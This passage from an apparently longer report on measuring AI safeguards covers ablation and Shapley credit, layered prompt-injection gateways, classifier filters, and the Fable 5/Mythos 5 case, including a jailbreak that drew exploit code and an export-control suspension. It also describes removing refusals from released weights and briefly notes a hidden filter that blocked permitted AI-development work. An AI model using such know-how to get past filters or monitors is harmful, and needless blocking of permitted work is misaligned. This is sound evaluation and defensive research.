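Even without safeguards, the model gives no harmful answer to a fifth of the requests because it doesn't know enough. Together, the two safeguards lower the rate of harmful answers by 75 percentage points. Evaluators can divide those 75 points between the safeguards in several ways, with very different results.

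### Testing each safeguard alone, or removing one

The simplest measurement compares one safeguard with none. Refusal training alone lowers the rate by 60 points, from 80% to 20%, and so does the filter alone. These reductions add up to 120 points, but there were only 80 points to remove. The sum is too high because either safeguard would stop many of the same requests, and the sum counts those requests twice.

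Ablation removes one safeguard at a time from the complete system. Removing the filter raises the rate from 5% to 20%, so the filter's measured contribution is 15 points. The measured contribution of refusal training is also 15 points. These add up to only 30 points because ablation counts only the requests that one safeguard stops and the other misses. It leaves out the requests that either safeguard could have stopped alone, which account for another 45 points.

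Testing a safeguard alone shows how well it would work if every other safeguard failed, while ablation shows how much protection the current system would lose without it. A safeguard with a low ablation score may still be strong, because another safeguard may provide the same protection.

In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) ran 25 trials of an AI assistant that operates a company's software, with and without a set of safety layers they had built. With the layers off, the software's own permission checks still stopped most violations. But in two cases the assistant changed the wrong record. The user had permission to change it, so the permission checks could not catch the mistake, and only the missing layers could have. The assistant also completed fewer tasks without the layers (17 of 25, compared with 23), partly because it no longer got useful error messages.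 With so few trials, the exact numbers mean little, but the results show why evaluators should look at which failures return when they remove a safeguard, as well as how many return.

### Replacing a safeguard

In a substitution test, the evaluator replaces one component with a better or worse one and leaves the rest of the system in place. The filter in the example misses a quarter of the harmful answers it judges. Suppose a new filter misses only a tenth. With refusal training on, the rate falls from 5% to 2%, a drop of 3 points. With refusal training off, it falls from 20% to 8%, a drop of 12 points, which is four times as large.

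Evaluators can also replace the real filter with one that allows everything or one that blocks everything. With refusal training on, the rate of harmful answers is 20% for the first and 0% for the second. A filter in that position can therefore lower the rate by at most 20 points, and the real one lowers it by 15. Because blocking everything makes the product useless, evaluators have to report false alarms alongside harmful answers.

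### The Shapley value

The Shapley value is a component's average contribution over all the orders in which someone could add the components. With two safeguards, there are two orders:

| Order | Credit to refusal training | Credit to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, then filter | 60 points | 15 points |
| Filter, then refusal training | 15 points | 60 points |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 37.5 points | 37.5 points |

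The two values add up to the total effect of 75 points. Shapley values always add up to the total, which makes them attractive for dividing credit. Each safeguard gets the 15 points that it alone provides and half of the 45 points that either could provide.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, use the general formula to study AI agents. Let *N* be the set of all *n* components, and let *v*(*S*) be the effect of switching on only the components in a set *S*. For safeguards, *v*(*S*) is the reduction in harmful answers compared with no safeguard. The Shapley value of component *i* is:

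φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of components in *S*. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the components in *S* come before *i*. The second is what *i* adds to those components. For the filter, *S* is either empty or contains only refusal training, and each case has weight 0! × 1! / 2! = 1/2. The result is ½ × 60 + ½ × 15 = 37.5.

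The main drawback is the number of tests. An evaluator needs to test every combination, which takes 4 tests for two components, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten.

Shapley values can also divide the credit for replacing components. Yang and colleagues built an agent with separate modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, all running on a small Llama model. They tested all 16 combinations of moving modules to a stronger model. A module's Shapley value is the average gain from giving it better weights. In the DeepSec comparison described earlier, the better prompt adds 41 of the 56 extra flaws when changed first and 6.5 when changed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 23.75.

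### When both safeguards miss the same requests

If the two safeguards' misses were unrelated, an evaluator would expect a rate of 5% with both in place. Each misses a quarter of the harmful answers, and a quarter of a quarter of 80% is 5%. But the same disguised request may get past both, in which case the rate with both could be 15%, for example, even if the other three rates stayed the same.

| Measurement | If the rate with both is 5% | If the rate with both is 15% |
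|---|---|---|
| Each safeguard alone | 60 points | 60 points |
| Ablation of either safeguard | 15 points | 5 points |
| Shapley value of each | 37.5 points | 32.5 points |
| Total effect of both | 75 points | 65 points |

Tests of each safeguard alone give the same result in both cases. Given those results, the miss rate with both in place could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, even if neither safeguard interferes with the other. Multiplying the separate miss rates gives 5%, but the true figure might be three times higher.

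Safeguards that work in different ways may overlap less. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of filter for Anthropic's Claude models: a separate language model that reads the conversation, and a probe, which is a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the errors of a probe and a language model were more independent than those of two language models. Pairing the probe with a small language model also stopped more attacks than pairing two language models, and used less compute.

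A second safeguard adds less when it flags the same conversations as the first. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring layer in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation after it responds. At a 1% false-positive rate, the layer flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures suggest that the layer could catch much of what the stronger classifier catches, more cheaply. Zhang and colleagues also report that it revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, which is better evidence that it adds something.

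### The figure a release decision needs

If the developer in the example publishes the weights, the filter stays on its servers. A person who runs the weights unchanged gets harmful answers 20% of the time, and a person who first trains the refusals away gets them 80% of the time. Which rate the developer needs depends on which person it is considering.

Ablation measures the 20% rate, because removing the filter from the hosted product recreates the configuration that has that rate. It measures the 80% rate only if the evaluator removes both safeguards together. Adding the increases from the separate ablations to the hosted product's rate gives 5% + 15% + 15% = 35%, less than half the true rate of 80%.

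The Shapley value doesn't give the right figure either. Adding the filter's 37.5 points to 5% gives 42.5%, which isn't the rate for any of the four configurations. The average includes cases that cannot occur after a release, such as an attacker who has removed the refusals but still has to get past the developer's filter. An average over the combinations would give the right figure only if it put all its weight on the configuration the attacker will use.

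The overlap between the safeguards does not affect the danger of the released weights. They give the same rates, 20% or 80%, whether the hosted product's rate is 5% or 15%. But a poor filter can make a release look less risky, because a developer that uses its own hosted product as the baseline would report an increase of 65 points if the hosted rate is 15%, compared with 75 points if it is 5%.

### Why position in the sequence matters

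Many products arrange their safeguards in sequence, starting with checks that use little compute and saving more intensive ones for doubtful cases. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) found that ablation can be misleading in such systems. It examined 19 layered defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in text an AI agent reads. Developers had assessed 16 of the 19 by removing or isolating parts. None had replaced a part's verdicts with a constant answer, and only one clearly stated what happened to the inputs that a switched-off part would have received.

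Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş then tested BARBICAN, a gateway from their research group that checks the inputs to an agent's tool calls. The test used 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. Early stages use rules and similarity scores to decide the clear cases. A small classifier called the arbitrator judges the borderline prompts, which numbered 7,453. The gateway blocks any prompt that remains unresolved.

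How much the arbitrator seemed to contribute depended on what "switched off" meant:

- If the gateway treated borderline prompts as allowed, 674 decisions changed, even though a later check still blocked most of those prompts.
- If it left them without a verdict, 135 decisions changed.
- If it treated them as attacks, which is what it normally does when the arbitrator fails, 12 decisions changed.

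The largest figure is 56 times the smallest, for the same classifier in the same system. Most of the 674 changes happened because allowing the prompts also bypassed the rule that blocks unresolved prompts, so they provide little evidence about the arbitrator's judgement.

Replacing the arbitrator's verdicts with fixed ones gave a clearer answer. When the researchers made it call every prompt an attack, 12 wrong decisions became correct, and when they made it call every prompt harmless, 140 correct decisions became wrong. The arbitrator's verdicts could therefore affect only 152 of the 25,000 decisions. All 152 were about attacks, so no classifier in that position could have made more correct decisions than one that always answered "attack".

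The researchers confirmed this by replacing the original arbitrator with a much stronger classifier, Prompt Guard 2. Given one attack and one harmless prompt from the borderline group, Prompt Guard 2 rated the attack as more suspicious about 92% of the time, compared with 37% for the original arbitrator. Yet it changed only 16 decisions, and the gateway blocked all 202 harmless prompts that it correctly recognised. When the researchers put the same classifier in an earlier stage, which scores prompts and helps decide where they go next, it changed 1,015 decisions. The gateway then caught slightly more attacks and raised fewer false alarms.

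The arbitrator had so little influence for two reasons. The earlier stages had already done most of the sorting, so 97% of the prompts that reached it were attacks and only 237 were harmless. The gateway's strict rules then discarded most of the arbitrator's "harmless" verdicts.

The quality of a late stage matters more when it receives both attacks and harmless prompts and is allowed to release some of them. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also simulated a sequence of public classifiers in which 48% of the borderline prompts were attacks and the rules allowed the arbitrator to release 1,231 harmless ones. In that simulation, the arbitrator made 972 more correct decisions than it would have by always answering "attack".

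The evidence is limited because the researchers chose which experiments to run on their own system, BARBICAN's developers had generated most of the prompts, and the 19 defences were a sample, not a systematic review. The researchers' advice is still easy to follow. They recommend reporting how many attacks and harmless inputs reach each stage, explaining what happens to those inputs when the stage is off, and running each stage with constant verdicts.

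Refusal training is also one stage in a sequence, since the model receives only the requests the input filter lets through. If the filter stops nearly all harmful requests, swapping in weights that refuse far less often may hardly change the product's score. For example, most of the difference between Sol and Astra disappeared when OpenAI's AutoReview safeguard was on.

A filter's contribution also depends on its position among other checks when a developer publishes it with the model weights. A filter that adds little as the last of five checks may add a great deal in a small company's product where it is the only check, so the company needs to test it in that product.

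### Components that help in one combination and hurt in another

In the invented example, each safeguard always helps, but real components can be less consistent. Liu (2026) found this in *More Is Not Always Better* by testing all 32 combinations of five scaffold components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, in which the model reviews its progress after each step. Liu measured capability rather than safety, but evaluators can compare safeguards in the same way.

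The main test was HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article. Each answer is scored from 0 to 1 by how closely it matches the correct one. The table gives three measurements of each component for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The first two are differences between Liu's published scores, and the third is the Shapley value Liu reports.

| Component | Gain when added to the bare model | Loss when removed from the full scaffold | Shapley value |
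|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.237 | +0.183 | +0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.052 | +0.068 | +0.028 |
| Reflection | +0.003 | 0.000 | +0.004 |
| Memory | +0.028 | −0.044 | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.029 |

Memory slightly helped the bare model, but the full scaffold scored higher without it. Testing memory alone would therefore lead an evaluator to keep a component that ablation would lead them to remove.

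Reflection mattered a good deal in some combinations, although it looks irrelevant on all three measurements. Adding it to tool use lowered the 8-billion-weight model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised a 70-billion-weight model's score by the same amount, from 0.369 to 0.441. Applying the Shapley formula to the larger model's scores gives about −0.001 for reflection, so the average is close to zero for both models and does not show the reversal.

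Using all five components was never clearly the best choice. Over ten runs, the smaller model scored 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it did best with three components, solving 43% compared with 24% with all five.

Reflection's harmful effect in the smaller model is fairly well established, because it also appeared in the ten-run average. The reversal in the larger model comes from a single run of 100 questions on a compressed version of that model, so it needs repeating. The results probably overstate the contribution of tool use, because that component also included the instructions for submitting a final answer. Rewording the components changed the ranking of the combinations, although tool use alone still beat the full scaffold each time.

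Because such reversals are possible, a developer that replaces its model should measure its safeguards again, even if it has not changed any of them.

### A filter switched on and off

Anthropic has published unusually detailed measurements of its own filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two filters, one that checks a model's input and one that checks its output. To train the filters, the researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution, and had a language model generate examples from it.

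Researchers tested the filters on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with thousands of automated attempts to get information about chemical weapons. With refusal training alone, 86% of the attempts succeeded. Adding the filters reduced that to less than 5%. The filters also raised the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computing required by 23.7%.

The false alarm rate is an essential part of this result, because a filter could resist attacks by blocking everything. An earlier prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people competing for prizes, but it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

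In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues added the safeguards one at a time and tested each version with prompts from the prize competition:

| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and input filter | 2% |
| Refusal training and both filters | 0.5% |

Adding the safeguards in this order attributes 2 percentage points to refusal training, 12 to the input filter and 1.5 to the output filter. The output filter's share might have been much larger if the researchers had added it before the input filter. Calculating Shapley values would require results for all eight combinations of the three components, four more than the researchers have.

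Even with no safeguards, the model seldom gave the harmful information, probably because the competitors had often changed what their questions asked for while trying to get past the filters. The low rate therefore does not mean that the model was nearly harmless. With refusal training alone, the success rate was about 14% on these prompts and 86% on the automated ones. Someone who has downloaded the weights faces no filter and does not need to disguise a request. An evaluator who wants to know how the model would behave after its weights are released should therefore include plain, direct requests and not rely on prompts written to defeat the hosted product.

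Cunningham and colleagues describe the successor to these filters. In the final version, a probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate language model for closer review. The table compares this version with the earlier filters and two intermediate designs. A weakness counts as serious if a single attack method got detailed answers to most of the test questions.

| Design | Extra computing, compared with the earlier filters | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
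|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier input and output filters | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads the input and output together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one for doubtful cases | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a separate filter for doubtful cases | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The large reduction in compute is convincing. The improvement in security is less certain because attackers found so few serious weaknesses. They found one in 198,000 attempts against the final version, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the earlier filters. If both were equally secure, a result this favourable to the new version would occur about 15% of the time. The tests also differed in the Claude models protected and in the attackers' questions and rewards.

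Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 study, but this overstates the improvement because their own version of the earlier filters refused only 0.073%. The final design refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones, so Anthropic accepted a few more false alarms in exchange for much lower costs.

An average over all traffic can also hide frequent refusals for a few users. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions. The filters on Anthropic's later model Claude Fable 5 at first blocked almost every biology question. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut those blocks by about 85% by rewriting the rules for its classifiers.

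## The same weights behind different services

Companies sometimes offer the same weights through two services with different safeguards. Comparing the services is a natural experiment, in which the company rather than the evaluator decided how they differ and who uses each. The company usually changes several components at once and gives the services to different people, which a controlled test would avoid. If vetted security engineers cause fewer incidents on an unfiltered service than the public does on a filtered one, the vetting may explain the difference.

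Natural experiments have the advantage of involving real customers, real attackers and the finished software, including faults that a laboratory copy might lack.

### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The group was part of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic had given selected partners Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that Fable and Mythos have the same weights.

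Fable's filters screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for signs of distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing one). When a filter flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the software notifies the user. For Glasswing partners, the stronger model answers cybersecurity requests. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biology researchers.

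| Service | Cyber filters | Biology and chemistry filters |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, for the public | On | On |
| Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners | Off | On |
| Planned version for biology researchers | On | Off |

Anthropic did not announce a service with both sets of filters off. Someone who stole the weights would have that combination.

When a request is flagged, a different model answers it, so the two products differ by more than a filter. Comparing Fable's and Mythos's answers to questions about hacking would mostly mean comparing Opus 4.8 with the newer weights.

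In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on exploit development, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks in general. In another set of cyber tests, Anthropic made Fable block flagged requests instead of passing them on, and Fable made no progress. The same filters can therefore appear to reduce the model's ability to Opus 4.8's level or to nothing, depending on what the software does after a flag. The tests with blocking did not include any attempts to evade the filters, so their results apply only to users who ask openly.

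Anthropic could make these controlled comparisons because it runs both products. They provide better evidence of how the filters affect plain requests than customers' use could.

### What the launch figures measure

Anthropic reported that Fable's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure measures how often the safeguards interrupt users, but it doesn't show how many harmful requests they catch. Suppose they trigger in 4% of sessions, and one session in 1,000 is malicious. Even if they caught every malicious session, 97.5% of the sessions they interrupted would be harmless. If they caught none but still interrupted the same harmless sessions, the trigger rate would only fall to 3.9%.

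Anthropic said that outside researchers competing for rewards had spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests rather than just a few. If such testers found universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate, 1,000 hours without one would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate as high as about one every 330 hours.

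Who does the testing also matters more than how many hours they spend on it. Anthropic's announcement says that the UK's AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, gives a more serious account. Citing Anthropic's own documentation, it says that AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. On either account, one skilled team got further in a short time than the reward programme did in 1,000 hours.

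An unnamed outside partner tried harmful cyber requests on Fable, both directly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. This is useful evidence about casual attackers but weaker evidence about determined ones, because a developer can train its filters against any technique that is already public.

Outside testers also need to know which safeguards are running. One of Fable's safeguards limited the model's help with developing advanced language models, and at first users got no notice when it took effect. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, the company made it visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". While the safeguard was hidden, an outsider testing Fable on this kind of work could have mistaken the safeguard's effect for a weakness in the weights.

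### The export-control order

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. CNAS describes the order as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

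The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their method got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic and the US administration disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the order gave no details and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to other developers would essentially halt new releases. According to CNAS, the administration said the report of the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and issued the order after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Two weeks later, CNAS still considered the severity contested.

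Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could produce the same results. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the new weights' distinctive abilities.

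This is an argument about marginal risk, and the evidence supports it for the outputs in Amazon's report. However, Anthropic does not describe how it prompted the weaker models. If it pointed them to the relevant code, it made their task easier, as AISLE did in its tests of the FreeBSD flaw. The comparison also covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained, and a more persistent attacker might have obtained more with the same method.

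### Repairing the filter

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Flagged requests still go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request, a user may get much the same answer as before, so the new filter probably removed little risk from the tasks in the report. It may have done more to stop people using the technique for harder tasks, where Opus 4.8 is much weaker than the new model.

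The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of approved US organisations on June 26. It lifted the controls on Fable on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. The product with fewer filters therefore came back first. This suggests that officials were willing to accept fewer limits on what the model would answer if they could control who used it.

The new filter also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the repair was worth the additional false alarms.

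Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a disguised harmful request has to look very safe to get through. It calls these extra blocks a "safety margin" and made the margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model. A wide margin makes the number of reported jailbreaks harder to interpret. If a filter blocks requests to find simple flaws, getting an answer to one counts as a jailbreak, even though the same answer from a less heavily filtered model would attract no attention.

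### A scale for judging jailbreaks

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic began to draft a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic published an early version in July 2026. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

1. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models.
2. Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack that the same technique works for. A technique that works on only one flaw scores zero.
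3. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill a person needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The total determines the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the calculated level if it seems to understate the danger, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known the technique is. The jailbreak in the Amazon report would probably be CJS-0, based on Anthropic's account of the report.

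Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious. Today, ordinary security scanners detect the flaw, so a jailbreak that produced the same output would score zero.

Scoring a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do is a sensible way to decide how quickly to repair a filter. But what attackers can already do can change between releases, so a low score means only that the jailbreak adds little to the baseline at the time.

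CNAS proposes a rival scale for the government to use. It also covers how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the results are and how many people could obtain it. It replaces ease of weaponization with "depth", which records whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in longer conversations and agent tasks. Depth would have been useful for describing AISI's findings, since a method that fails after one answer is much less useful in a long attack.

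CNAS also wants public bodies to reproduce each jailbreak, test it on several companies' models and judge its severity. Developers currently have a large say in that judgement. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies listen to outside testers but dispute how serious their findings are, and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies and so has both direct experience of disclosure and a stake in how it works.

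Anthropic does not appear to have published a finished version of its scale since July. In September it reported finding no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak of its newest cyber safeguards. If the term means the same as in the draft, this covers only the top level, and there could still have been a jailbreak rated "high".

### The split since June

Anthropic has kept the arrangement but changed what the filters block. In August it made the biology filters interrupt less often (see the previous section), though requests about life sciences research and development still went to Opus models. In September it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again as one model with two levels of safeguards.

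According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding product could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber filters than with Fable 5, partly because Anthropic now allows Fable to look for software flaws. Anthropic still diverts requests to write exploits or to test a network by breaking into it. The 60% reduction therefore combines better filters with a more permissive rule, and Anthropic does not say how much each contributed. To track false alarms over time, an evaluator would need to score the old and new filters on the same requests, using the same definition of harmless.

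The same announcement allows a rare direct comparison of the two products on ordinary work. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Since the weights are the same, most of the five-point gap probably comes from the safeguards, which passed some tasks to weaker models. The gap varies with the kind of work. On a test of scientific tasks, the next version of Fable scored 74.6% and the next version of Mythos scored 75.3%, a difference well within the margin of error Anthropic had given for that test in September.

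The current versions date from November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes them as the same underlying model. Security and biomedical organisations can now apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* adds that in most Claude applications, flagged cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8, while flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3% and Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%. The main model has improved since June, but Opus 4.8 still answers flagged cyber requests, so the filters hold back more capability and their failure would matter more.

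### What a leak would release

None of Fable's filters are in the weights. If someone stole the weights and ran them, every request would go to the strongest model, including those that Fable passes to Opus 4.8. Anthropic keeps records of Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days by default, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, but it would have no records of what the thief did with the weights.

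Hosting a model also lets its developer remove access and update filters for every customer. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 p.m. and was removing access for all customers when it issued a statement that day. It then replaced the faulty filter for everyone in less than three weeks. Neither removing access nor replacing the filter would have affected a stolen copy of the model.

For most uses, a leak would add little capability, because the public can already use these weights through Fable. Most of the increase would be in the subjects that the filters cover. In cybersecurity, the difference between Mythos's scores and those of Opus 4.8 gives a first estimate of the increase. In biology, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not reached the company's threshold for help with creating new kinds of biological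 or chemical weapons. Anthropic said the second judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

Even Mythos's scores may understate what someone who stole the weights could do. Mythos 5.1 still refuses malicious requests at about the same rate as Mythos 5, and a thief could try to train those refusals away or build a better scaffold. But running such a large model would take expensive hardware, so a leak would help an organised group sooner than a lone attacker.

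The case is much weaker evidence of how much harm the filters prevent. Anthropic has not published how many attackers tried Fable, gave up or went to another service. Because Mythos users are vetted, their behaviour can't show what the public would do without the filters. Most of the figures also come from Anthropic, which had a commercial reason to show that Fable was safe enough to sell and, after June 12, that the jailbreak was minor. Even some of the outside opinions reached the public through Anthropic. For example, it reports that the US government's testers at CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but it gives no figures from their tests.

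### DeepSeek R1 in the app and on other computers

Outsiders can make a better comparison when the developer has published the weights. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1, which it also offered through its own app. Users soon noticed that the app avoided subjects that are politically sensitive in China. This safeguard is censorship, which many users don't want, but evaluators can test whether it comes from the weights or the app in the same way they would test a filter against weapons questions.

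The magazine WIRED compared R1 in DeepSeek's app with a copy hosted by the American company Together AI and another on WIRED's own computer. When a reporter asked the app how the Chinese authorities treat journalists who cover sensitive subjects, R1 began a detailed answer, but an apology then replaced it. The weights had produced the answer, so something outside them must have removed it. The copies outside the app avoided this kind of deletion but still refused some questions or repeated the Chinese government's position, which no filter on DeepSeek's servers could have caused.

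*R1dacted*, a 2025 study by Naseh and colleagues, examined the refusals that remain after R1 is downloaded. The researchers collected politically sensitive questions that R1 would not answer but other models would, and concluded that the refusals probably came from choices made in training. Perplexity, an American search company, trained a version of R1 to answer such questions and published it as R1 1776. This training changed a behaviour in the weights, as does removing refusals from other open-weight models.

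Suppose an evaluator asks 100 sensitive questions and counts how many get no factual answer. The count is 80 in the official app, 55 with the downloaded weights and 5 after retraining. In this hypothetical case, the filter and any other hidden components of the app account for 25 of the 80 failures, and trained behaviour that retraining can remove accounts for 50. The 25 excludes questions that the downloaded model already fails to answer without the filter. As with other overlapping safeguards, the same filter might therefore block far more answers from the retrained model.

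For this comparison to work, the evaluator has to use the same version of R1, the same wording and the same language throughout, and repeat each question. The app may have a system prompt that outsiders cannot see, and another host may add its own filters, so a copy on the evaluator's own hardware gives the cleanest result. That copy has to be the full R1, which has 671 billion weights, too many for an ordinary laptop. Many people who run "R1" at home are using one of the smaller models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. Those models have different weights, and some of their refusals may come from Alibaba's or Meta's training rather than DeepSeek's.

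## Using the evidence to decide on a release

Until DeepSeek published R1's weights, outsiders could not test them separately from the filter in DeepSeek's app. A developer can test its own model this way before a release, while it can still change its plans. No single source describes the whole assessment, so the steps below combine published recommendations with inferences from the experiments.

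### An evaluation procedure

1. List the product's components and mark those that a release would hand over. This is an inference from how developers build products, though Tse and colleagues do something similar when they pick out the safety measures that depend on the developer's control.
2. Name the harm, the actors and their resources. Kapoor and colleagues' threat modelling covers all three, and Tse and colleagues supply four groups of actors. Stating a budget in money, computing and time is an inference. Without one, "well-resourced" could mean thousands of dollars or millions.
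3. Test the product as deployed, including with jailbreaks. Tse and colleagues recommend assessing hosted products as the provider runs them. The result shows what attackers can get if the weights stay private.
4. Switch off the filters, system prompt and monitoring that would stay behind, and repeat the test. This is an inference from the ablation studies. It represents someone who downloads the weights and leaves them unchanged.
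5. Train the refusals away in a private copy and test again. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, and Tse and colleagues consider worst-case tests with hostile fine-tuning necessary for an open release. The increase is the safety gap.
6. Give the altered copy good tools, relevant documents and any further training the actor could afford. OpenAI added a browser and misuse training. Trying several public scaffolds is an inference from the DeepSec results, and supplying documents after fine-tuning is an inference from EleutherAI's experiments.
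7. Test the best existing alternatives with equal effort. The comparison comes from Kapoor and colleagues. The demand for equal effort is an inference from the gpt-oss study, in which only OpenAI's own model received the misuse training.
8. Report the range of plausible results and compare it with limits written down before the tests. Tse and colleagues ask developers to report the wider uncertainty of estimates for open weights. Publishing the limits in advance would answer METR's complaint about OpenAI's undisclosed thresholds.
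9. Retest after a material change. Tse and colleagues list changes in training data, post-training methods, architecture, tool use and agent abilities, and the form of release. The scaffold experiments suggest adding better public scaffolds to the list, although after a release the developer can only warn people about what it finds.

In a hypothetical example, a developer makes 400 attempts at a set of dangerous tasks with each version of its model and another 400 with the best existing open-weight model.

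| Version tested | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Product as deployed | 2% |
| Weights without the outside safeguards | 9% |
| Refusals also removed | 24% |
| Tools, documents and further training added | 31% |
| Existing open-weight model, with the same treatment | 26% |

The decision depends mainly on the last two rows, which show an increase of 5 percentage points. With 400 attempts per model, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 11 points, so the test would not show that the increase is within a developer's limit of, say, 8 points. About 3,900 attempts per model would narrow the interval to 3 to 7 points if the rates stayed the same. The developer would also need an absolute limit on the rate, which is 31% here, because small increases from successive releases add up.

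A developer short of time can test the unmodified weights first. If they already exceed the limit, the developer doesn't need to create a more dangerous copy and guard it against theft. If they pass, the developer still needs to test the altered versions. The intermediate scores also help the developer decide what to fix. For example, if the score rises sharply when the developer turns off the filters, the system had been relying on software that the release would not include.

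### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Tse and colleagues' framework covers the whole decision, from identifying risks to governing the model after release. Z.AI publishes powerful open-weight models, so it helped write guidance for its own releases. The framework sets risk thresholds by weighing four dimensions together:

- Deployment environment means where people run the model, under what rules and with what oversight.
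- Threat source means whatever could trigger the harm, including attackers, careless users and faults in the model itself.
- Enabling capability means what the model can do without additional safeguards. Evaluators should look especially for "bottleneck" abilities, the ones that decide whether an attack can succeed at all.
- Societal resilience means how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for instance through better computer security or checks on DNA orders.

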